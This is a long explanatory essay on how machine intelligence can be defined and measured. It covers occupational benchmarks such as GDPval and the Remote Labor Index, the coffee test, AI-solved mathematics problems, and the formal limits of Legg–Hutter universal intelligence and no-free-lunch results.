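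The formula handles an old puzzle about a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic list. Choi calculates that a list covering all conversations of 100 words would have a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, however convincing the replies. More surprisingly, the formula implies that an electronic circuit that adds numbers of a fixed length does not know addition, because a circuit for longer numbers needs more parts, while a short program that gives the same answers does know it. Choi accepts this consequence, which shows that the measure rewards economy and generality. These are scientific values in the sense of the previous section, and good ones.

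Choi says that the density depends on the choice of domain, such as arithmetic or chess, and on the level of description. A brain described by its synapses and the words it produces is a different system from the same brain described by its molecules. His account of meaning also applies only where someone can specify what a correct output is. A program that copies whatever it receives has a short, fixed description and an unlimited supply of independent outputs, so the same formula implies that it knows copying. Nobody would call it intelligent for that, but the formula doesn't rank arithmetic above copying, so whoever picks the domain has to supply the reason for doing so.

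Chen judges rival definitions of intelligence by Carnap's four criteria: similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, fruitfulness for science and simplicity. He finds prediction the most promising basis for a definition, but not enough by itself, because a system could foresee everything and do nothing about it. He therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions.

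Carnap's criteria can conflict, and someone then has to decide how much everyday meaning to give up for a more useful classification, as zoologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish. The dispute about paperclips also returns, because Chen's definition depends on what "benefit" means. If a machine benefits whenever it achieves its goal, the paperclip maximiser benefits enormously and Chen's definition is a form of the instrumental account. If benefit means being better off in a way that does not depend on the machine's goal, an evaluator must first say what is good for a machine, which is at least as hard as saying what is good for a child.

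## Choosing the tasks

An evaluator who has defined "intelligence" must still choose which tasks to give the machine. Skill at reaching goals can only be observed when a machine pursues particular goals, and there are far more tasks than anyone could test. Many evaluators have started with work that people are already paid to do.

### Paid work

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe several tests of this kind. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Under OpenAI's charter, the machine must outperform people rather than just do the work acceptably, but only at "most" of the valuable work. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Michael Bhaskar suggested giving a machine $100,000 and seeing whether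 it could make a million within several months. A speculator could pass that test by luck, and most people who are good at other jobs, such as nursing, would fail it.

Jobs are an attractive source of tasks for an evaluator because somebody has already decided that the work needs doing, and wages roughly indicate how much they want it done. But no one can test a machine on every job, so the evaluator has to take a sample.

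To choose the tasks for OpenAI's GDPval test, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US gross domestic product. From each sector they took the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the highest total wages, except for retail trade, which supplied four, making 44 in all. They had the language model GPT-4o label every task that the US Department of Labor lists for an occupation as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60 per cent of it, after weighting for relevance, importance and frequency. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote test tasks from their own work.

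Patwardhan and colleagues left out manual work and any task that involves communicating with other people, proprietary software, personal data or a lot of tacit knowledge. These exclusions remove more of some jobs than others. Among the 44 occupations, only general managers earn more in total than registered nurses, but GDPval can sample only the part of nursing that produces a computer file. The researchers used wages to choose the occupations but not to weight them in the scoring. Experts graded the models on 220 tasks, five from each occupation, so concierges, who earn $1.8 billion a year in total, count as much as software developers, who earn $239 billion.

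Also in October 2025, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, published a different test, the *Remote Labor Index*. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They removed categories that require physical labour, teamwork or contact with the client, and those whose results can't be judged immediately, such as improving a website's search ranking. They then paid freelancers in the remaining categories an average of $41 for each sample of past work, and added some projects from elsewhere. One project involves producing three designs for an existing bathroom and six furniture layouts for the flat around it. Others involve making product animations or a browser game.

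| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from | 44 mainly digital occupations in nine large US sectors | 23 categories of freelance work |
| Size | 1,320 tasks, of which experts graded 220 | 240 projects |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| What counts as success | Experts prefer the machine's work to a professional's, or call it a tie | A reasonable client would accept the machine's work, and it is at least as good as the professional's |
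| Best score in October 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |

Both teams said they were measuring economically valuable work, and both compared AI with paid professionals, yet the best score on GDPval was 19 times the best score on the freelance projects. The models were similar, since both teams tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The tasks differed more. The freelance projects are longer and more visual, and Mazeika and colleagues note that GDPval concentrates on tasks common to many professions, such as writing and web searches. A journalist in October 2025 could have cited a careful paper to report that AI matched professionals on nearly half of their work, or on almost none of it.

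Part of the gap arises because Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories. Their reason was that AI could already do many of those projects, which therefore "would not provide much information". They dropped whole categories, but did not go through the remaining ones to remove projects that a model had solved. Excluding these categories makes sense for a test that tracks progress, since tasks every model can do don't help to compare models, but it lowers the score. Suppose the missing writing jobs make up a tenth of freelance work and machines could do four-fifths of them. Including them would have raised the best score in October 2025 from 2.5 per cent to about 10. That is still low, so the paper's broad conclusion holds, but its figure does not measure the share of all freelance work that AI could do.

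Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best score on the Remote Labor Index had risen to 16.1 per cent by July 2026. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the top model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with almost twice the runner-up's score. It attempted only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the evaluation, but it would have scored 14.6 per cent even if it had failed the rest.

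The makers of both tests defend them as ways to anticipate economic change. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so adoption and growth figures show a technology's effects late. A test of what models can do might give earlier warning. Mazeika and colleagues add that previous tests of AI agents focused heavily on software, research and writing, which are only part of what freelancers sell. The projects in their test took professionals about as long as a random sample of Upwork jobs did.

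### Work without a wage

Neither test includes a parent getting a child to sleep. Economists have long known that national income falls when a man marries his housekeeper and stops paying her, even if she does the same work. GDPval starts from the same accounts. Its largest sector is real estate, and the US figures for that sector include the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, although the accounts leave out unpaid housework.

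An evaluator can use wages to choose tasks without believing that raising children matters less than selling insurance. Wages depend partly on how many people can do the work, not only on how much good it does. Some valuable activities have no price because selling them would defeat their purpose. Citizens aren't paid to vote or attend public meetings, for example, and the law forbids them to sell their votes.

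A machine could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter and still be unable to calm a frightened child or help two neighbours settle a quarrel. But many kinds of unpaid work have paid counterparts, such as the work of nannies, cooks and mediators, so a test that covered every paid job would require most of the abilities that a household needs. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index miss those abilities mainly because they also exclude physical work and dealing with people. GDPval's list for health care, for example, includes medical secretaries but not the aides who wash and feed patients at home.

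Citizenship is harder to capture this way. A freelancer's client specifies what they want, and a good deliverable meets that request. A voter has to work out for herself what is worth wanting, and Müller and Cannon think this sort of judgement separates the general from the soldier. An evaluator who thinks intelligence includes judgement about goals will find little evidence of that judgement in either test, however high the scores are.

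In "Levels of AGI" (2023), researchers at Google DeepMind proposed grading systems by performance and generality. According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, the DeepMind researchers rejected economic value as the only standard and wanted to include tasks that people value for other reasons, even if those tasks are harder to automate or quantify. But they left out physical tasks, including most cooking and childcare.

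### Making a cup of coffee

In 2010, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine has to go into an average American home and make coffee. Goertzel and two co-authors used the test in a definition of AGI in 2012, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did so in 2022.

"Levels of AGI" excludes physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this exclusion "unexplained" and find it odd, because physical tasks are no harder to turn into a test than others. For example, anyone can check whether a machine has made a cup of coffee. They argue that favoring mental tasks over physical ones is a normative choice that influences which machines people build.

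There is a good reason for the exclusion, whether or not the Google DeepMind team had it in mind. The coffee test requires both reasoning and physical skill, and a person can have one without the other. The machine has to find the kitchen, guess which cupboard holds the filters and work out how an unfamiliar appliance operates, but it also has to pour hot water without spilling it. A person paralysed from the neck down could work out everything but couldn't pour the water, and nobody would think her less intelligent for that. Wechsler objected to verbal tests for much the same reason.

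An evaluator could distinguish a lack of knowledge from a lack of hands by giving the machine a camera and letting it direct a human helper in making coffee. If the coffee is decent, the machine lacked only hands. This works less well for tasks where much of the knowledge is in knowing how to move, such as lifting a frail man out of a bath. The dispute over whether that kind of skill is part of intelligence is largely about what the word means.

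The choice still serves some purposes better than others. Researchers who want to compare language models can reasonably ignore physical tasks, because most of those models have no bodies. So can people worried about a machine that designs weapons or manipulates voters, since it could do great harm without doing any physical task. But a care home that wants to buy help with lifting and washing would learn almost nothing from a test on a computer, and a machine that couldn't do that work wouldn't meet its needs even if it were called AGI. So besides pointing out that somebody made a choice, the critics can name people whose needs the definition leaves out and a different choice that would include them.

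The coffee test is also somewhat parochial. It is set in an "average American home", which implies particular appliances and cupboards, so a capable adult from a village without electricity might fail at first. Testing the machine in homes in several countries would reduce this problem, though it would be less convenient. It would also show whether the machine could adapt to an unfamiliar kitchen or had only learned American ones.

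### Famous problems in mathematics

AI companies have also tested their systems on problems that nobody had solved. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of seven problems for which a mathematical institute offers prizes of a million dollars each. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in the affair, who compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over the champion Garry Kasparov. The paper asks whether mathematics might soon be "solved", as people have said of chess and Go.

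An open problem has advantages as a test of ability. The machine can't have copied the answer, because no one had found it. Generations of failed attempts also show how hard the problem is for people, whereas an examiner who writes new questions can only guess how hard they are.

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that language models can now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". But they objected that using such problems as a benchmark harms the subject, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new idea, and other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying it until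 a student could learn it from a textbook. If a machine produces proofs faster than people can digest them, the number of solved problems can rise without any gain in understanding.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, gives an example of what a person can gain from a problem without solving it. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by looking at the gaps between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, and the gaps between those are always 6. He found that if you start with *n*th powers and keep taking differences, you eventually reach a constant, *n*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*). He made no progress on the theorem, but when his teachers reached the topic years later, he understood it far better than he would have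 otherwise. If a machine had given him the proof, he would not have made this discovery.

Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but not with its account of what mathematics is for. He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who mainly want understanding, and value problems because they lead to it. He places himself among those the declaration might seem to criticize. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and did not sign either, would probably do the same. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he is driven less by the beauty of mathematics than by the wish to solve difficult problems before anyone else.

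The distinction between companies that value answers and mathematicians who value understanding is therefore too simple. A love of solving problems also doesn't make a mathematician happier with AI systems. Someone who works for the pleasure of being first has more to lose from them than someone who only wants to know why a theorem is true, and Tsimerman does worry about the future of the field.

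In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that even people who care only about useful answers need to understand the subject, because otherwise they can't tell which questions to ask mathematicians. If he is right, the dispute is partly about facts, since companies that produce proofs without understanding would eventually run short of good questions. This prediction depends on whether machines can also learn to pose good questions, which an evaluator could test.

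Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind, replied to the declaration in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He agreed that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but said that understanding had always been selective. Mathematicians routinely rely on theorems whose proofs they haven't fully absorbed, and no one could absorb everything in the longest proofs. He added that if celebrated problems turn out to be fairly easy for a machine with enough computing power, that is itself a discovery. This last point weakens the case for using open problems to measure intelligence. Centuries of failure show that a problem is hard for people, but the difficulty may come from something people happen to be bad at, such as keeping track of a thousand cases.

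M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, wrote the other reply on the website. He accepts that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities count papers, journals compete for results, and young mathematicians learn to "publish or perish" before their careers begin. He thinks it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it. The companies have applied this existing standard more ruthlessly than any university could.

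The medallists object to what the race for solutions does to mathematics, not to treating solutions as evidence of intelligence, so their complaint casts no doubt on the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem or the ability needed to find it. But the dispute does affect whether an evaluator would say AI is now better than humans at mathematics. An evaluator who thinks mathematics is about solving problems would test machines on open problems, where they are doing extremely well. One who thinks it is about the growth of human understanding would also ask the machine to explain its ideas, credit earlier work, suggest new questions and teach a graduate student. Solving many problems doesn't show how a machine would do on these other tasks.

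### Tests built for a declared use

A forecaster who wants to know how AI will affect office jobs should choose tasks that office workers are paid to do. Adding tasks such as making coffee, serving on a jury and solving open problems in mathematics, in order to be neutral, would make the forecast worse. The forecaster's purpose determines the choice of tasks. People who dislike that purpose can still check whether the tasks suit it.

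Stating the purpose also makes criticism more useful. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness. But because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, they think even high scores would not show that AI could take over whole digital professions. They accept the aim of measuring economic effects and identify where the tests fall short of it. Benchmark designers could respond by adding tasks in which the machine must find out what the client wants, and Patwardhan and colleagues have said they are working on more interactive tasks.

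Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Brand and Burnham's review, has taken purpose-led selection about as far as it can go by testing models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that many benchmarks keep to tasks that are easy to grade, which is one reason high scores can coexist with modest economic effects. In November 2026 Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two of them topped Epoch's own index of general capabilities. These tasks represent only the work of one small organisation, but they are the right sample for a manager there who is deciding what to delegate.

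A model that beat the professionals in more than half of GDPval's comparisons would have done well on self-contained desk work from 44 of the 831 occupations that Patwardhan and colleagues considered. The result of such a test is not a measure of intelligence as such. The model might still be mistaken for AGI as OpenAI defines it, because the company's charter refers to "economically valuable work" and the full title of the GDPval paper ends with "Economically Valuable Tasks".

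Mazeika and colleagues argue that the ability to do paid work can be evidence of general intelligence. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but it couldn't do the jobs they took next. A machine that could do all current remote work, without having been trained narrowly for the test, would probably have enough of a human being's general skills to learn new jobs as they appeared. This is plausible for a machine that scores close to 100 per cent and can also do the kinds of work that the index leaves out. A score of 16 per cent is very weak evidence of general intelligence, though a low score doesn't prove a lack of intelligence either. About 18 per cent of the deliverables in the original study contained corrupt or unusable files. A client would have good reason not to pay for these, but they are poor evidence of how well the machine can reason.

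Several researchers, including Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, helped to create both the Remote Labor Index and a definition of AGI built on ten cognitive abilities. They distinguish the definition, which concerns the abilities of a well-educated person, from the index, which concerns the automation of remote work. Someone who wants to know how intelligent a machine is, with no particular job in mind for it, can't use a list of tasks chosen for a particular job.

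## Whether counting every possible task removes the choice

Counting every possible task would avoid favouring any particular job, and Legg and Hutter tried this in 2007. Their phrase about achieving goals "in a wide range of environments" informally describes an equation that adds up a machine's success in every environment a computer could simulate. Later mathematical work, some of it by Hutter, shows fairly precisely how far this attempt at neutrality succeeds.

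### Building the measure

The equation describes an *agent* and an *environment* that take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses whether two tossed coins will land with no heads, one or two. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. With fair coins, the best plan is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good player will eventually notice and change the guess.

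An agent's *policy*, written π, is its rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. "Always guess one" is a policy, and so is the way a person at a keyboard chooses what to do. Every agent aims to collect reward, but environments reward different things, such as winning at chess or finding the way out of a maze. This lets Legg and Hutter cover every goal that a computer could score, without listing any.

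The *value* of a policy in an environment is the total reward it can expect there. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 on every turn, while another explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 on every turn. After 100 turns the totals are 90 and 36, but after turn 640 the explorer has the higher total. Which agent is better depends on how patient you are, so even this definition involves a choice. Legg and Hutter did not want a setting for patience in a definition of intelligence, so they admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The balance between early and late rewards is then part of each environment.

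The last step is to combine the values. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight, because the weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, justifying this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. An examiner who asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next number is 58. Examiners mark 10 as correct because its rule is simpler.

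To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a fixed universal computer, which they call the *reference machine*. A trillion zeros have low complexity, since a short loop can print them, whereas a trillion coin tosses will almost certainly have no short program. The complexity of an environment μ, written *K*(μ), is roughly the length of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. The universal intelligence of a policy is then

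$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^{\pi}$$

where *E* is the set of all computable environments with bounded rewards and *V* is the value of the policy π in the environment μ.

Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards will score higher. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had devised earlier. AIXI treats every computable environment as one it might be in, gives simpler environments a higher starting probability, and picks the action with the best expected outcome. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an exact score, since no program can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this because they were offering a definition, not a practical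 test.

### The reference machine

Legg and Hutter write that universal intelligence "does not depend on any subjective criteria". They mean criteria such as the opinions of human judges, and in that sense the claim is correct, because their equation, unlike the Turing test, does not need an interrogator. A few paragraphs earlier, however, they concede that choosing a different reference machine may reverse the ranking of two agents.

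The length of a program depends on the machine it is written for. Any universal computer can simulate any other, so changing the machine lengthens a program by at most the length of the simulator, which is a fixed number of bits. That hardly matters when measuring a string with a complexity of a trillion bits, but it matters more here because each added bit halves an environment's weight. Suppose one agent succeeds only in environment X and another only in environment Y. If X takes 5 bits and Y takes 7, the agents score 1/32 and 1/128, so the first scores four times as much as the second. On a machine where X takes 7 bits and Y takes 5, the ranking is reversed, even though each environment's program length has changed by only two bits.

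Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that for any environment he could construct a universal machine that simulates it when given the one-digit program "1" and requires every other useful program to start with a long row of zeros. The chosen environment then has a weight of one half, and all the others together have as little as Hibbard likes. If he chose chess and left a total of 0.01 for everything else, Deep Blue could score close to 0.5, while a highly capable general learner that never won a game would score less than 0.01. Every computable environment would still have some weight, as the definition requires.

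### How far the score can move

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, took this much further. They describe their findings as "entirely negative" and conclude that the measure is entirely subjective because it depends on the choice of machine. These are the most damaging results about the original claim, which Hutter also co-authored.

In their simplest example an agent's first action decides everything. If it starts with action A, it receives the maximum reward forever, and if it starts with action B, it receives nothing forever. Leike and Hutter give this environment a weight of 0.999 and divide the remaining 0.001 among all computable environments in the usual way. Suppose that an agent's score on the usual weighting is *v*, which always lies strictly between 0 and 1. On the new weighting its score is

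$$0.999 \times 1 + 0.001\,v > 0.999 \quad \text{if it starts with A},$$

$$0.999 \times 0 + 0.001\,v < 0.001 \quad \text{if it starts with B}.$$

No agent scores anything in between. An agent that starts with A and then repeats one pointless action forever beats the most capable learner that happens to start with B. If we swap the rewards, so that B leads to paradise and A to nothing, the two groups change places even though the agents are the same.

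Leike and Hutter proved that the problem is general. AIXI has the highest possible score if the same machine defines both the agent and the measure. But if the machines differ, its score can be as close as you like to the minimum, whether you fix the measure and choose the machine for AIXI or the reverse. Any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, also scores as close as you like to the maximum on some machine.

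The proof that AIXI can behave badly uses a "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward after the first departure. Some reference machines make this environment very simple, and an AIXI defined on one of them initially assigns a high probability to the possibility that any departure will end all future reward. It therefore follows the policy unless the policy yields very little reward, and it never learns that the alternatives were harmless.

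The choice of machine does much less damage to prediction than to action. A predictor with poor initial assumptions still sees what actually happens each time, so changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors. An agent sees the results of the actions it takes but learns nothing about those it avoids. In a game that rewards each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic AIXI could keep getting only a third of the bits right, when random guessing would get half.

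Another of their theorems shows that, over all computable environments, no system does at least as well as another on every task and better on some. That is the only kind of comparison that weights cannot reverse. Even a superb chess player, for example, does worse than one who resigns at once in an environment that rewards resigning. For policy P to beat policy Q on this standard, the two must at some point respond differently to the same history, or they would earn the same rewards. But some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that responds as Q does and no reward to one that responds as P does. Q does better in that environment, so P does not beat Q on this standard.

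Evaluators who add tasks in order to be neutral may therefore make their rankings depend more on how they weight the tasks. On a short list of sensible tasks, one machine may be better at everything, so the weights don't affect which machine ranks higher, but once the list includes every computable environment, the weights affect every comparison.

### Giving every task the same weight

An evaluator could try to avoid favouritism by giving every environment equal weight. This is possible if the number of environments is finite, but then no agent can do better than another. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known result of this kind, the "no free lunch" theorem, in 1997. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) states the theorem for all the functions from one finite set to another, each of which assigns a score to every possible choice. Averaged equally over all these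 functions, every method of searching for a good score performs equally well.

A small example with three boxes in a row shows why. Each box may or may not contain a coin, so there are eight possible arrangements. Two searchers, Near and Far, may each open two boxes, and both begin with box 1. Near then opens box 2 if box 1 had a coin and box 3 if it didn't. Far does the opposite.

| Boxes with coins | Coins Near finds | Coins Far finds |
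|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

Whatever a searcher finds in the first box, each of the other boxes contains a coin in exactly half of the remaining arrangements, so the first result cannot help with the next choice. But suppose coins tend to lie together, so that boxes 1 and 2 usually match. If we count the four matching arrangements twice, the totals become 13 for Near and 11 for Far. Near is now the better searcher because its method suits the way the coins lie.

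Hibbard proved a similar theorem about agents. He considered finite environments that never return to an earlier state, which he thinks is true of the physical universe. If all such environments of a given size have equal weight, every agent has the same measured intelligence, the average of the possible rewards. Learning is useless here because an agent cannot predict an environment's future from its past behaviour. An evaluator who chose equal weights in order to be fair could therefore not rate a skilled agent above one that acts at random.

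Critics have used Wolpert and Macready's theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because the measure weights environments unequally. This is right, but it means that the differences between agents' scores depend on giving simpler environments more weight. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), anyone who claims that a search method is good has to argue for a distribution of problems that favours it, and otherwise has "no formal justification" for the claim.

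The theorem does not make intelligence meaningless. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint explain that when every problem in a finite set is equally likely, all methods tie only if the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that for every problem in the set, the set also contains every version with the same scores shuffled among the choices. In the example with the boxes, a set that includes one arrangement of a single coin would have to include the other two. Igel and Toussaint report that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form such a set. Scores on real problems usually have some pattern, and a method that exploits the pattern can do better than one that does not. An evaluator can therefore get a meaningful ranking of ability in the actual world, but only by making some claim about what that world is like.

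### The search for a natural machine

Universal intelligence can be defended on the grounds that nobody would choose these unnatural machines, but it is hard to define "natural" without just listing the machines one likes. Hibbard's machine treats chess as simpler than counting, and Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural. If all natural machines gave much the same rankings, the contrived ones would matter little.

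A promising idea is to compare how easily machines imitate each other. A machine may have something odd built into it if it needs a very long program to imitate an ordinary machine, or if an ordinary machine needs a very long program to imitate it. Leike and Hutter calculated upper limits on both lengths for two of their bad machines. One uses the dogmatic prior, and the other uses an "indifference" prior, which makes all actions look equally good to an agent that cares only about its first *m* steps.

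| Bad machine | Extra bits for the ordinary machine to imitate it | Extra bits for it to imitate the ordinary machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior, lifetime of *m* steps | *K*(*U*) + *K*(*m*) + a constant | *m* |
| Dogmatic prior, policy π, threshold ε | *K*(*U*) + *K*(π) + *K*(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

*K*(*U*) is the length of the shortest program that simulates the ordinary machine on itself. The threshold ε sets how low AIXI's expected reward must fall before it will consider abandoning the policy. If ε is 0.001, AIXI keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward.

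A limit on these lengths would work fairly well against the indifference prior. For a lifetime of 1,000 steps, the figure in the right-hand column is 1,000 bits, and it grows with every further step. The dogmatic prior is harder to exclude, because with a threshold of 0.001 its figure in the right-hand column is only 10 bits, and its figure in the middle column is also small if the policy is simple, such as always doing nothing. So a machine can be close to an ordinary one in both directions and still make AIXI behave absurdly. Leike and Hutter also object that someone must first choose the ordinary machine from which to measure the distance.

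Some evidence suggests that simple machines give sensible results. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness turned the definition into a practical test by running agents in environments generated by random programs for a simple universal machine called BF. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and minor changes to the machine made no qualitative difference. They admit that this is "one data point", but BF was the first and only machine they tried, so they had not searched for one that worked. Legg and Hutter had also found that the order of their simplest agents, from a random one to one that plans two steps ahead, was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine.

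This is encouraging when one agent is more capable than another in almost every way, because most reasonable weightings will then rank it higher. But evaluators mainly disagree about machines with different strengths, like the runner and the thrower in the decathlon, and agreement in the easy cases is weaker evidence that weightings will agree on these.

Someone might still find a canonical machine by mathematics alone. The most serious attempt is *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* by Markus Müller (not the Müller who wrote with Cannon). He begins with a sensible universal computer and a string of a million coin tosses. The chance that a random program will print that string is about 1 in 2^1,000,000. He then defines a second computer that prints the string if its program is "0" and imitates the first computer if its program starts with "1". On the second computer, the chance is at least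 a half. Both computers are universal, and the standard theory gives no reason to prefer the first.

Müller noticed that the bad computer can imitate the good one if someone puts a "1" in front of the program, but the good computer can imitate the bad one only if it receives the million digits. He therefore imagined a random walk among all universal computers, in which each step leads from a computer to one that it imitates. The walk would rarely visit computers that are hard to imitate. If the proportion of time spent at each computer settled down in the long run, it would show how natural that computer was without anyone having to choose.

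The proportions don't settle down. Müller constructed an endless chain of computers, each of which nearly always leads on to the next, and he compares it to a computer virus. A walk that enters the chain has a real chance of never coming back. The proportions do settle for some restricted collections of computers, but he proved that no such collection can be the uniquely natural one, because relabeling the outputs of all its computers by a fixed rule gives another collection that works just as well. He argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine will meet this obstacle, because strings are names for things and mathematics cannot determine what to call them. This argument covers attempts nobody has made yet, so it is less certain than his theorems, but nobody has got past the obstacle so far.

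### Environments as voters

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, gives up the total score and only compares agents in pairs. He suggests treating environments as voters in an election, where each one votes for whichever agent earns more reward in it, or for a tie. He ignores the margin, on the grounds that every environment has an otherwise identical twin whose rewards are all 10,000 times larger.

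Some rule still has to turn the votes into a winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when a finite number of voters rank three or more candidates, a voting rule can meet two modest conditions only if one voter is a dictator. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, and the group's ranking of two candidates must depend only on how voters rank those two. Here a dictator would be a single environment that decided which agent was more intelligent. That would be a poor test because, for any agent and any one environment, another agent gets the same reward by blindly repeating a memorised list of moves.

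With infinitely many voters, rules without a dictator exist. Each corresponds to a mathematical object called a free ultrafilter, which amounts to a list of the groups of voters large enough to win. For any way of dividing the voters into two camps, exactly one camp is on the list. If two groups are on the list, so is their overlap, and no single voter is a winning group. Alexander uses these rules to prove things that nobody has proved about Legg and Hutter's score. For example, he proves that if a team acts as one of two agents depending on the first thing it observes, replacing both agents with more intelligent ones makes the team more intelligent.

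However, there are many free ultrafilters, and they can rank the same agents differently. If we number the environments, and one agent wins in all the even ones and another in all the odd ones, some ultrafilters will rank the first agent higher and others the second. Logicians have also proved that nobody can write down a complete example of a free ultrafilter, so an evaluator could not settle the matter by publishing one. Alexander does not claim to have removed the choice. He calls the ultrafilter a "catch-all parameter" for the decisions that a measure of intelligence involves, and thinks it better to leave them visible than to hide them in a definition. He also thinks different electorates may measure different kinds of intelligence.

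He also identifies a decision that depends more on attitude than on mathematics. He compares an agent with a copy that stops playing as soon as it has earned a total reward of 1. If environments never give negative rewards, the copy cannot do better than the original. If they can, the copy keeps rewards that the original may later lose, although the original will sometimes earn far more. Alexander thinks that which of them is more intelligent should depend on "how risk-averse we are".

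### Bennett's interpreter

Bennett (2023) argues in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* that the problem starts earlier, with the assumption that software can be intelligent by itself. He uses *f*₁ for a program, *f*₂ for the interpreter that runs it and *f*₃ for the world in which it pursues its goals. The program's performance is *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), so nobody can say how good *f*₁ is without knowing *f*₂. Similarly, an excellent bread recipe will fail if the cook thinks "teaspoon" means "cup". Bennett calls the idea of a software mind "computational dualism", comparing it with Descartes's view that an immaterial mind controls the body.

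Bennett proposes to treat the mind as part of the environment. A task in his system consists of a set of possible situations and the responses that count as correct in them. He assumes that all tasks are equally likely, because any other assumption would suggest that the environment "makes a value judgement about goals". Some agents still do better than others, despite what Hibbard's theorem might suggest, because a less specific rule is correct for more of the tasks. Bennett proves that the best way to learn from examples is to adopt the least specific rule that fits them, and he takes this as an objective upper limit on intelligence.

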